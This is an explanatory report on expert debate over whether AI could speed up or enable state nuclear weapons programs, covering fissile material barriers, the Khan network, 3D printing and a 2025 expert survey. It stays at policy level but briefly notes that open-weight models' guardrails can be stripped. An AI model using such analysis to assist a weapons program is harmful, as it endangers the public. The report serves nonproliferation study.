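# Expert assessments of whether AI could speed up state nuclear weapons programs

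## What state nuclear programs need and what AI uplift would mean

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Nine states have them today, and only North Korea has joined the group in the past twenty-five years. But in *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a task force of former officials and scholars thought it plausible that three to five more states would seek nuclear weapons within a decade. Harvard's Belfer Center convened the task force with the Carnegie Endowment and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

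Early worries about artificial intelligence (AI) and weapons of mass destruction were mostly about amateurs. Technology leaders have warned for several years that public chatbots might help a malicious novice make such a weapon. Nonproliferation specialists also ask whether AI could help a government, which has laboratories and budgets, build nuclear weapons faster or better. Some think AI adds little to what a state's scientists can already do, some expect it to speed up capable states without bringing weaker ones up to their level, and some think it could weaken the barriers to building nuclear weapons. They disagree partly about facts that governments keep secret, but much of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different stages of the work, kinds of state and kinds of help.

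### The stages of a program

The most widely usable map of the work comes from Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study of AI and weapons of mass destruction that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for. They divide a weapons program into five stages:

- Research and development builds up the necessary knowledge and carries it from the laboratory toward working processes.
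- Acquisition secures the raw materials, equipment and facilities.
- Production makes the critical materials and components in quantity.
- Weaponization turns those materials into a usable weapon, through design, fabrication, assembly and testing.
- Delivery supplies a missile, aircraft or other means of getting the weapon to its target.

Bajema and Zarka drew up these stages for biological and chemical weapons too, and they fit nuclear work a little loosely. Weapon design, for example, appears under both research and weaponization. A program has to master every stage, so even excellent help with one does not produce a weapon if the program is stuck on another.

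The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is usually producing the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, call getting enough of it the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon. Uranium is common in the Earth's crust, but only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and separating that isotope from the rest requires industrial-scale facilities. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted in a separate plant. Both routes are expensive and involve facilities and activity that outsiders can look for.

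In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains why international controls came to focus on nuclear material. Even before the first test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists understood that the bomb had no essential secret that a government could keep. The physics was spreading, and a determined state could probably manage the engineering. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore account for the nuclear material held by states without nuclear weapons and check that none is missing.

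Skeptics argue from this history that AI mostly supplies knowledge, and if lack of knowledge was never the main thing holding states back, more of it should not change much. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because getting the material is not the only barrier, a state that already has the material no longer faces that barrier, and AI might conceivably help make the material too.

### Four meanings of uplift

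Uplift is what a program can do with AI beyond what it could do without it. Bajema and Zarka use the word only for help to novices, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI improves what skilled and well-resourced actors can do. Under the broader definition used here, raising the ceiling is also a kind of uplift, and it is often the relevant kind for state programs.

This definition depends mainly on the comparison with the counterfactual, a program that has no AI. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, Stewart (2024) framed the comparison as a test of whether a large language model (LLM, the type of system behind chatbots) plays a new role or repackages what anyone could find online. Stewart judged that a model that breaks a production process into steps probably adds little, because books and websites already do so.

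Uplift is harder to show for a state, because a government without AI still has trained physicists, conventional simulation software and intelligence services. It may also have foreign help. The Belfer Center task force notes that Pakistan's nuclear technology ended up aiding the programs of Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bajema and Zarka add that engineers solved many of the relevant problems decades ago by ordinary methods. An AI system that solves them again may provide no uplift, even if the achievement is impressive.

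Even with the counterfactual settled, "AI could help a state get the bomb" can mean at least four things.

AI uplift can mean that a state gets a weapon it could not otherwise build. This is the boldest claim, and supporting it requires showing that AI removes whatever was stopping that state. Most states that might build a bomb choose not to, so for many industrial countries the obstacle is political. AI would not obviously remove that obstacle, though a cheaper or less risky program might tempt a government that had ruled one out.

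AI uplift can mean that a state gets the weapon sooner. Several lines of work run side by side, so time saved on one shortens the program only if the others were waiting for it. If a design team finishes a year early but the fissile material arrives on the old schedule, the weapon is still ready on the old schedule. Adding up the hours that AI saves at each step can therefore overstate how much sooner the state would have a weapon.

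AI uplift can mean a better weapon, or one that its owner can maintain with more confidence. This kind of uplift matters mainly to states that already have an arsenal, and AI could provide it without ever helping a new country acquire nuclear weapons.

Uplift can also mean that the state hides the work better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) formally modeled this as a competition between technologies that help a program hide and technologies that help others find it. Secrecy can lead to the first kind of uplift, because a state that would have faced sanctions or air strikes may finish a weapon if nobody notices in time. But AI also helps inspectors and intelligence agencies, so the net effect depends on how much more it helps one side than the other.

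People often conflate these claims. The Belfer Center task force wrote that developing nuclear weapons "could become easier, faster, and cheaper". Each of these three claims might be right, but evidence that AI speeds up a calculation is relevant to "faster" only under the condition above, and barely relevant to whether a country that lacks enriched uranium can get a bomb.

### Why states are not terrorists with bigger budgets

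Much of the public discussion of AI and weapons is about terrorists. Governments face different problems, so conclusions about whether AI would help one do not apply to the other. According to the Belfer Center task force, several government studies have concluded that a capable terrorist group might be able to make a crude bomb if it obtained enough fissile material. Such a group would try to steal material that a state had produced. A government that wants an arsenal has to spend years producing the material itself, and then make weapons it trusts to work.

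Their resources differ just as much. Bajema and Zarka expect terrorist groups and poorer states to rely on public chatbots and commercial software, which are prone to confident errors that only an expert would catch. A rich state employs such experts and can also train its own models on specialized data, including secret data that no company has seen. These models would include predictive AI, which forecasts or optimizes within one task, and generative AI, which produces new text, code or designs.

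This makes an AI company's safeguards much less important. Stewart's proposals for stopping chatbots from helping with weapons, such as a second program that checks the answers, apply to models that companies offer to the public. Stewart mentions in passing that governments and defense companies may train their own niche models. A government could more easily use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out that users can strip out such a model's guardrails. A government that does this needs nobody's permission and leaves no record of its questions on a company's servers.

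States face obstacles of their own. Bajema and Zarka mention bureaucratic inertia, departments that work in isolation, and the fact that people who can build advanced AI rarely work in the same institution as people who know nuclear engineering. Secrecy makes this separation worse because a secret program cannot freely hire or consult. A government that cares enough can usually pay to reduce these obstacles.

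States differ too much to be assessed as one group. Nuclear-armed states have working designs, production lines and, in some cases, records of many test explosions. In a second essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that AI would be of little use in design without such records, so "the rich will get richer", first the United States and perhaps Russia, Britain and France. Long does not expect AI to alter the spread of weapons to new states or the growth of existing arsenals unless a country also has the data and invests in modeling. China is a possible exception because it has the money and computers but less test data. Long thinks its designs could advance very quickly if it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing.

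Threshold states do not have nuclear weapons but have much of the technology needed to make them. The standard example is Iran before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, when it had uranium enriched to 60 percent and some of the skills for building a device. If a state already has material, weaponization makes up more of the remaining work, so help with design and engineering could matter more than it would in other states. Newcomers have neither the material nor much of the industry. They have the most to learn, so AI could in theory help them most, but they still have to build the industry and produce the material.

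Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI may affect development more in countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than in established powers, which have already optimized their designs. This seems to conflict with Long's view, partly because Long is considering better designs drawn from test data, while Bajema and Zarka are considering states catching up on problems that others solved long ago. All three doubt whether AI can do much for weapon design in a state without access to classified data.

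### The assessments, and what most of the literature is about

Few people have assessed AI's value to a state program in any detail. When Allison and Herzog's article won a prize, Herzog (2025) described it in *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* as one of the first systematic assessments of how AI may reshape proliferation. Authors often make such claims about their own work, but the small number of other assessments supports this one.

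| Author | Institution | Date | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | February 2024 | Framework of five ways a language model might assist | Little beyond public sources yet; code and simulation likeliest |
| Bajema and Zarka | Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation; James Martin Center | September 2025 | Expert elicitation (structured collection of specialists' judgments) | "An accelerator, not an equaliser" |
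| Belfer Center task force | Harvard, Carnegie Endowment, Nuclear Threat Initiative | September 2025 | Deliberation and expert briefings | Some barriers already lower |
| Allison and Herzog | Yale; ETH Zurich; James Martin Center; Harvard | 2025 | Formal model, heuristic and not predictive | Depends on hiding against detection |
| Shaw and colleagues | Nuclear Threat Initiative | November 2025 | Interviews with 32 experts | Covert enrichment could get easier |
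| Long, for the Federation of American Scientists | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | March 2026 | Short expert essay | Helps states with test data most |

Every entry is based on judgment or theory. The James Martin Center appears three times and the Nuclear Threat Initiative twice, so the six rows are not six independent opinions.

Far more think-tank writing on AI and nuclear weapons covers command and control than weapons programs. Command and control means the sensors, communications and decisions through which a state would launch weapons it already has. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) searched the literature in February 2025 and found several hundred works since 2022. Leaving aside military authors and writing on arms control, Lin found that the works were mostly negative because of fears about stability and accidental escalation. A single chatbot-assisted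 search is rough evidence, but individual papers fit the pattern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names command and control and autonomous nuclear systems as the most likely early uses. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, discusses AI advice to presidents, targeting and the danger that fast conventional war spills over into nuclear war. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also writes about launch decisions and escalation. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentator complained in June 2026 that researchers and policymakers had become fixated on the fear of AI launching weapons.

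Shaw and colleagues say the mainstream discussion is about AI coming to control nuclear weapons and AI helping low-capability actors acquire them. Neither subject covers a competent government that uses AI to build nuclear weapons.

Three recent institutional reports show how thin the coverage is. The Federation of American Scientists based its report on a roundtable of more than sixty people in February 2026. Participants listed weapons research among eight places where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise, mentioned simulations of explosions and aging, and rated such use as less risky than AI in decision-making. They were thinking of states that already have arsenals. The report's findings and policy options don't address whether AI could help a state without nuclear weapons get them. Only Long's background essay does.

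Several of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviewees had serious concerns that AI, together with advanced manufacturing, could make fissile material easier to obtain, especially through secret uranium enrichment. They also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues discuss proliferation and terrorism under one heading and refer to "malign actors", so it is not always clear whether a concern is about governments. Their discussion of that risk does not cover weapon design by new states.

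The Belfer Center task force made the most direct claim of the three groups. It wrote that AI, 3D printing, specialized machine tools and other technologies have already reduced some technical and knowledge barriers, and that AI can reduce the expertise that weapon design requires. The passage does not separate AI's effect from that of the other technologies, give an example, or estimate how large the effect is. The claim deserves some weight as informed opinion because the panel included several former senior intelligence and defense officials, but readers cannot check it from what the task force published.

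### AI in December 2026

Several of these judgments are about much weaker systems than the ones now in use. Stewart wrote about GPT-4, found that language models could not produce working engineering designs, and thought it foolhardy to rely on one for any critical task. The Belfer Center task force finished deliberating in July 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams. They can carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

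The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap is a little wider in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and an October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven months. Nuclear programs run for years, so a state loses little by waiting half a year for a model it can run privately. However, these figures come from general and cyber tests, and the lag in weapons-related physics or engineering could be different.

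As a result, the older assessments' claims about AI's unreliable answers and lack of design ability need to be re-examined, while their claims about fissile material and classified test data depend much less on which model was current. Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly, and that AI combined with capable robots, or AI that matched human knowledge in every field, could take over more of the work that now needs experienced people.

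## The view that AI changes little for states

Skeptics make two main arguments. Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, concludes that AI cannot provide what a state without a bomb lacks. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, finds that many states that acquired earlier technologies struggled to use them.

### Stewart's five pathways

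In the February 2024 framework, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Stewart listed five ways a language model might help produce them and judged each one. The last column below compares those judgments with what models can do now.

| What the model would do | Stewart's verdict, February 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Break a production process into steps and list what each needs | Little value, because books and websites do the same | Unchanged, since the information was public anyway |
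| Diagnose faults from a user's logs, photographs or video | Possible with text; images and video expected soon | Leading models routinely read images |
| Write code that simulates a process or checks a design | One of the likeliest areas of help | Models complete day-long software projects |
| Design working parts | Not possible | Some engineering skill, often narrow |
| Send a design out for manufacture | Not possible | Agents can operate outside services, so the design itself is the main limit |

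Stewart's example of the fourth item was the paper's cover, an AI-generated picture of a control room in which the writing was gibberish.

Stewart expected more from the third item. Engineers who design reactors and missiles depend on specialist modeling software, some of it free and some proprietary. Stewart thought language models would first make that software easier to use and might eventually replace it. Making it easier to use would help little if a government already employs people who can run it, but replacing it could matter more, at least to a state that cannot buy the best programs.

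Stewart concluded in the 2024 framework that models might help in ways that go beyond what is in books and on the web, so the framework does not fully support the view that AI changes little. At a seminar in Vienna that same month, Stewart said that AI could help fix machining flaws, improve the flow of production and speed up the coding of simulations, according to the host's summary, VCDNP's *Generative AI and Non-Proliferation* (2024). All of these would make the work faster or smoother, which is one of the meanings of uplift.

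Stewart was reassured in 2024 mostly because the models of the time were limited. They produced false information, had not been trained to build simulations or working designs, and lacked specialist insight beyond what their training data contained. It was also unclear whether they could provide anything that the original sources did not, particularly tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Stewart warned that these limitations might disappear, "even rapidly", as models improved.

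Two of Stewart's four doubts have largely gone. AI companies now train their models heavily on code, mathematics and science. Allison and Herzog explain that companies would do this even if nobody wanted help with weapons, because a model that is good at science in general sells to more customers. Specialist knowledge is also easier to add, because users can connect a model to a private library of documents, and governments have better libraries than most. Models still make things up, but less than they did. Allison and Herzog credited the models of 2025 with engineering skills that only human experts once had, but added that this expertise was often narrow, that models could be less reliable than human researchers, and that people still had to review complex work where mistakes would be serious. The need for review matters less to a state, which has physicists who can do it. Only the doubt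 about tacit knowledge is largely unchanged.

### The 2026 statement

By 2026 Stewart's position sounded firmer. In *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (Global Security Review, 2026), an article about a recent webinar, Muhammad Shahzad Akram, a researcher at a Pakistani institute, reported Stewart as saying that AI will not give states nuclear weapons that they could not otherwise build. Stewart's reasons were that AI cannot "magic up" fissile material and that nobody has shown that a language model can pass on the tacit knowledge a state needs for weaponization.

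Akram's account is second-hand and misspells the names of two of the four experts. Akram called the webinar "Atoms for Algorithms", a phrase that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has used for the alliance between nuclear power and the AI industry, as Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reported. The webinar was almost certainly *The nuclear–AI nexus*, a briefing by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on what AI means for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had the same four experts and the same three themes. The exact wording of Akram's summary may be unreliable, but the substance fits what Stewart had written two years earlier.

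The reasons given for this view have changed since 2024, mostly for the better. The first is that AI does not remove the need for fissile material. Nobody disputes this, and it still holds for models better than GPT-4. The dispute is over whether AI can help the people who build and run an enrichment plant or a reactor. Stewart's remark, as reported, does not address that question, and it does not apply to a state that already has the material.

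For such a state, the argument depends entirely on tacit knowledge, and on that point Stewart claimed only that evidence is lacking. That fairly describes the public record, but it only weakly supports a prediction, because hardly anyone has published a test. A state program may also need less of this knowledge from AI than a novice would, because some of its staff will have learned it in civilian nuclear work or other industries.

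Stewart's claim is also narrower than it sounds because it covers only weapons that a state "could not otherwise build". A fair number of industrial countries could build one without AI if they decided to and had enough time, so nothing AI did for them could count against the claim. The claim is substantive only for states that lack the industry or have tried and got stuck. Stewart is probably right about those states for now, since access to a model does not give a country precision manufacturing or trained nuclear engineers.

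That leaves open whether AI could speed up a program that would succeed anyway. Stewart's own 2024 examples suggest that it could speed up parts of one. Speed can also affect whether a program succeeds at all, because other governments have more time to find a slow program and then impose sanctions, sabotage it or bomb it. If AI shortened a program by two years, and the program would otherwise have been stopped in its last year, the state would have gained a weapon it could not have built without AI.

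Stewart's first reason is also relevant here, however. Fissile material is usually the main obstacle, so if AI does not help with it, most of the hours AI saves elsewhere will not bring the weapon any closer. The statement is therefore strongest against the idea that AI could let a state build a bomb from nothing, reasonably strong against the idea that it could greatly speed up the program of a state without fissile material, and weak when the state already has the material.

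Not everyone at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies shares Stewart's view. Herzog, who is also affiliated with the center, thinks AI could matter a good deal. In April 2026 the center brought more than a hundred experts to Asilomar, California, to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. The center's headline announcing the resulting principles described AI as changing the risks of both.

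### Montgomery on what states can absorb

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the core essay of a 2025 policy forum on the scholarly network H-Diplo, Montgomery argued that new technologies do not help or hinder proliferation on their own, because states have to absorb them and other states react. Montgomery therefore expects AI, 3D printing and remote sensing to have a small net effect in either direction. This argument could hold even if AI systems became excellent nuclear engineers.

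The essay divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they put it into regular use. In integration, they rework their existing systems to accommodate it. In what Montgomery calls stabilization, outsiders try to contain or reverse its effects. Open-weight models have made diffusion trivial for AI, so Montgomery's case now depends on the other three stages.

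Technology is difficult to adopt because states tend to receive it as devices and written instructions, without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed it. Its inventors may also have assumed access to a domestic supplier of some metal, or a pool of precision engineers, that the new owner does not have. Complex technology is even harder to adopt, since mistakes are easy to make and hard to diagnose. Montgomery uses the term absorption capacity for the general strengths that help a state handle these problems, which are money, capital, room to experiment and a mature organization. A state that lacks them can end up worse off than if it had never acquired the technology, because it commits itself to an approach it cannot carry out.

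A weapons program is also a large network of sites and people, and a change in one part forces changes in the rest. As an example of poor integration, Montgomery describes a program organized around one way of producing fissile material, which may be very hard to switch to another. Introducing AI would also require changes elsewhere in the program. A system that finds faults in a production line needs instruments that monitor the line, honestly kept records, and managers who will act on unwelcome findings.

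Some governments do not want nuclear weapons enough to build them. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, and Argentina and Brazil as countries that pursued them in a limited way. Lack of a clear motive appears to have significantly influenced all seven, although Montgomery concedes that motivation is hard to study.

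Montgomery expects a small net effect even when a technology gets past the first three stages, because in the fourth stage export controls, better monitoring, sabotage and arms control counteract its effects. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this kind of balance "quasi-homeostasis", meaning that actors in a system respond to one another in ways that dampen change.

### The Khan network

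Montgomery tests the argument on cases where ready-made technology should have sped up proliferation, if it ever does. By one scholar's count, which Montgomery cites, states transferred sensitive nuclear technology to one another at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002. The best-known supplier was A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, for use in Pakistan, and later built a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

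According to Montgomery, the centrifuge design that Khan took from Urenco mostly slowed down the programs that used it. Urenco had already given up on the design. The plans contained errors and gaps, and they did not explain the reasons for the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler project of its own to pursue them, and then had to change its other enrichment plans to match. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge took six years to complete, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two on average. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems with less industry to solve them, and Khan later said that they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

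Khan's network also made its customers easier to detect, because they all bought the same parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they could trace the cargo of one ship, the *BBC China*, back to the factory that had made it. Knowledge of the equipment later helped with the sabotage of Iran's enrichment program, including the Stuxnet computer virus.

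North Korea is the exception, because it chose a better centrifuge design and quickly moved to making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this has added to its arsenal, but argues that Khan's centrifuges did not speed up North Korea's first test, in 2006, because that test used plutonium.

The Khan case is good evidence that a shortcut can set a weapons program back. It is weaker evidence that Khan slowed proliferation overall, because that depends on how programs would have gone without him. Pakistan did get its weapons, and North Korea has more of them than it would have had otherwise. The one recipient that absorbed the technology properly gained a lot from it, so the case fits the view that help is most useful where competence already exists at least as well as it fits the view that help does not matter.

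Two differences between Khan's plans and an AI model count against Montgomery's conclusion. First, a model can try to explain why a designer might have preferred one option to another, which a set of drawings cannot do, though the model's answer might be wrong. Second, Khan had to ship physical goods between countries, and those shipments produced the warnings that exposed his network. A downloaded model leaves no such trail, but the program using it still has to buy or make equipment, so outsiders would lose only some of their clues.

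### 3D printing as a precedent

Specialists had a similar debate in the mid-2010s, when the worry was additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, which builds objects in layers from a digital file. A 2015 article on a *Washington Post* blog said that people could already print guns at home and that nuclear weapons would be next. The more careful version of the worry was that states would exchange files that customs officers couldn't inspect, get around sanctions, and make sensitive components in small workshops that nobody would notice.

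Official and expert reviews soon tempered these claims. Montgomery quotes the technology assessment office of the German parliament, which in 2017 called ideas about 3D printing "often highly exaggerated". Printers were slow and had trouble with large parts. Printing still required a lot of manual work beforehand and afterward, and engineers knew less about the strength of printed parts than of machined ones. The office still raised the idea of requiring export licenses for the most powerful machines. Montgomery cites a James Martin Center study from the same year for the statement that there is no evidence that 3D printing has increased the risk of states or anyone else acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

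Montgomery adds some reasons why the effect should stay small. Operating the printers well takes a lot of tacit knowledge. Some of the raw materials are already export-controlled, and orders for them could alert intelligence agencies, as orders for metal tubes once did. Printing the parts would not hide the enrichment plant either, because printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat is probably what revealed a secret North Korean enrichment site. Montgomery thinks the technology is more likely to benefit advanced nuclear-armed states such as the United States, whose national laboratories have had some early success with it.

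No new state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons since the warnings began. That is weaker support than it seems, because very few states have been trying, and a state that did 3D-print components for a secret program would not announce it. The evidence is also getting old. Montgomery writes that there is "currently" no evidence of increased risk, but relies on a study from 2017. Allison and Herzog, on the other side, describe 3D printing as maturing fast and shrinking the potential footprint of a weapons program, but the specialist articles they cite for its nuclear uses date from 2015 and 2019. Neither side offers a recent measurement of what 3D printers can do for a nuclear program.

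It is debatable how far the precedent of 3D printing applies to AI. It does show that observers can mistake access to a tool for the ability to use it, and the early warnings about chatbots and bombs seem somewhat similar. But a 3D printer is a machine that someone has to buy, supply and maintain, and it does one kind of job. People can start using a language model in an afternoon, for tasks as different as programming and fault diagnosis. AI has also improved much faster since 2023 than any of the 2017 reviewers had reason to expect of printers. The two technologies may also work together. Allison and Herzog worry about AI that helps people use advanced manufacturing, which would lower the skill barrier that made 3D printing disappointing.

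### Badly run programs

Some nuclear programs fail despite money and foreign help, and several political scientists blame how governments run them. Montgomery draws on Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of why Iraq and Libya failed to build nuclear weapons. From this research, Montgomery concludes that regimes built around one ruler's personal power and patronage seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they manage their programs badly. Military-led regimes of this kind are an exception.

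Khan's customers fit the pattern. Libya's leaders, for example, may have wanted a bargaining chip as much as a weapon. Pakistan, Khan's own country, fits it in part. Montgomery writes that its uranium and plutonium programs competed destructively and that hardly anyone supervised Khan.

If poor management holds a program back, better technical advice will not help it much. A ruler who promotes people for loyalty can ignore correct advice from an AI as easily as from a physicist. Montgomery notes that governments that ask for outside help are often the least able to use it. The same may be true of the governments most tempted to use AI as a shortcut. But AI could also reduce management problems. A ruler who distrusts the scientists might use it to check their progress reports, and a program that needs fewer experts might be easier to manage. Both possibilities are speculative, and the historical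 research cannot settle them because it predates capable AI.

This research is also only partly reassuring. The number of nuclear powers has stayed low because the states that most wanted a bomb have often been bad at building one, and many states that would be good at it have not wanted one. This combination has little to do with technology and could change for political reasons. A well-run industrial state that stopped trusting its allies would have both the motive and the absorption capacity, and Montgomery's barriers would do little to slow it.

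### The reply that AI is already absorbed

Montgomery says little about AI itself, and most of it concerns the detection of weapons programs. The essay is also cautious about AI's usefulness for detection. In one trial at an American national laboratory, for example, machine learning applied to news articles failed to spot known proliferation risks. The AI studies it cites date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Its conclusion that AI will not much help proliferators therefore rests on an analogy with centrifuges and printers.

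Allison and Herzog dispute Montgomery's analogy between AI and older technologies. They argue that the historical cases involve specialized hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so a government will probably find skilled users in its own population. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. They add that AI evolves and spreads faster than the older technologies did and might automate some of the transfer of tacit knowledge. They also argue that a government that had thought a bomb too complicated could come to see it as feasible.

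The reply works well against one part of Montgomery's argument. The gap between getting the technology and using it is far smaller for AI than it was for centrifuges, because nobody needs a foreign supplier, a procurement network or a decade of training to start using a chatbot. The reply works less well against the rest of the argument. Racing a drone takes nearly the same skill as flying one in combat, but using an AI assistant well is very different from running an enrichment plant. A program whose staff use AI fluently still has the same industry, records and managers. Stewart says nobody has shown that AI can automate the transfer of tacit knowledge, so that claim cannot serve as a premise against the skeptics.

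The underlying disagreement is about what nuclear programs lack. For the idea that machines may soon stand in for skilled personnel, Allison and Herzog cite works including "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons", a 2025 chapter by Jeffrey Kaplow and Ryan Musto in the Oxford University Press collection *AI in Society*. Kaplow, who once analyzed foreign nuclear programs for the Central Intelligence Agency, gave a talk based on the chapter at the College of William & Mary, where he now teaches. *AI Club hosts Professor Kaplow for talk on future of nuclear weapons*, a report in the student newspaper The Flat Hat, paraphrases him as saying that a lack of nuclear engineering knowledge and research is one of the biggest obstacles to proliferation today, and that AI could in theory fill the gap. Stewart starts from fissile material and reaches a different conclusion. The two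 positions are closer than they look, since making the material is itself largely an engineering problem, and the paraphrased claim is only that AI could fill the gap in theory.

The two camps also interpret the same history differently. Montgomery points out that governments tightened export controls after they discovered Iraq's secret program in 1991 and again after they exposed Khan, and expects them to do the same if AI or 3D printing ever lowers the barriers significantly. Allison and Herzog note that each improvement came only after a crisis. Inspectors had largely missed the Iraqi program until 1991, and a country that moved faster than Iraq, or ran its program better, might have had a weapon before governments tightened the controls.

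## The view that AI speeds up capable states without making others their equals

Bajema and Zarka take a position between these two camps. They expect AI to help mainly the nuclear weapons programs that already have skilled people and money, calling it "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Of the main assessments, only theirs surveyed specialists about each stage of the work. That makes it the best public record of what specialists thought in 2025, although the published version leaves out most of the results.

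### How the study worked

The project looked five to ten years ahead. Bajema and Zarka began with a literature review and preliminary interviews, and used them to write a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents rated their agreement on a scale for some questions and could write comments for others. They saw only the sections that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions. Most of the core nuclear questions received 20 to 42 answers, from people in government, universities and industry whose backgrounds ranged from nuclear engineering to nonproliferation policy and AI. The team also held a workshop where experts discussed the findings and outlined plausible near-term scenarios.

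Bajema and Zarka deliberately favored people who advise or support government decision-makers. They explain that most writing on the subject is speculative and that there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programs to study. This is a sensible reason to ask experts, but the experts face the same shortage of evidence.

Bajema and Zarka expect AI to change nuclear weapons work less than biological or chemical weapons work. They argue that AI can directly affect weapons work only if someone has turned that work into data a computer can process or automated it with machines that AI can improve. AI can also have an indirect effect through technologies such as 3D printing, which turn digital files into objects. Much of biology is already digital, because laboratories store and share genomes as files. Nuclear weapons work is less commercial and slower to change, and its most useful data are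 secret.

### What the experts expected at each stage

In research and development, most respondents agreed that predictive AI could help with weapon design, especially simulation and 3D modeling, if good data were available. They thought generative AI would help modestly, and less with specialized or classified designs. Bajema and Zarka add that AI could help less experienced states search the open scientific literature, which covers the basic science of nuclear weapons well but not the details of working designs.

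Bajema and Zarka write that AI may help a program manage its supply chain and obtain materials covertly, but their summary of the nuclear survey includes no result for the acquisition stage.

Bajema and Zarka agree with Stewart that AI cannot create fissile material, but their respondents thought it could help operators optimize and troubleshoot enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel). The respondents expected scarce data and the complexity of the work to limit the benefit. An article by He and Degtyarev in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) expressed more confidence that AI could raise output and cut costs in these processes. Bajema and Zarka's respondents also expected 3D printing and robotics to bring incremental gains for non-nuclear parts and some weapon components, but doubted that either would help much with the most sensitive ones,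 such as plutonium cores.

Bajema and Zarka list three ways AI could help with weaponization: improving the design of the nuclear part of the weapon, replacing some physical tests with simulations, and predicting when components will wear out. All three depend on test and maintenance data that a newcomer mostly lacks. Their examples for delivery, such as missile guidance and early warning, mainly interest states that already have an arsenal or are close to having one.

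Bajema and Zarka head their nuclear findings "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They conclude that AI cannot replace hands-on experience in assembling and maintaining nuclear systems and does not significantly reduce a program's overall cost and risk.

Bajema and Zarka use the word "accelerator" broadly, applying it to all three kinds of weapon and to everything from research to use. Their respondents expected the greatest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation, none of which is part of building a nuclear weapon. Respondents also agreed that AI can "accelerate, optimise, or support" many phases of the work, but that wording is so broad that someone who expected slightly better maintenance schedules could agree with it as readily as someone who expected AI to save years. The study does not estimate how much time AI would save at any stage, or whether that stage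 would be holding up the rest of a program. It is decent evidence that specialists expect some tasks to go faster, but much weaker evidence that a state would get a bomb sooner.

The appendix is also less reassuring than the main text. In it, Bajema and Zarka write that AI combined with 3D printing and robotics could shorten timelines, shrink production sites, help a program avoid detection and help overcome the lack of tacit knowledge. They list lower infrastructure and personnel costs among the forces drawing AI into nuclear weapons work, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that AI does not significantly reduce cost and risk. The main text is probably describing AI on its own in 2025, while the appendix describes what combinations of technologies might do later. Bajema and Zarka say that within five to ten years AI could go from making existing processes more efficient to enabling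 new capabilities. Their reassuring assessment is therefore much firmer for 2025 than for the end of the period they studied.

### Three tests for claims about AI and weapons

Bajema and Zarka object to the assumption that a weapons program will benefit from AI just because AI is powerful. They propose asking what problem AI would solve, whether anyone intends to build the weapon, and which barriers would remain.

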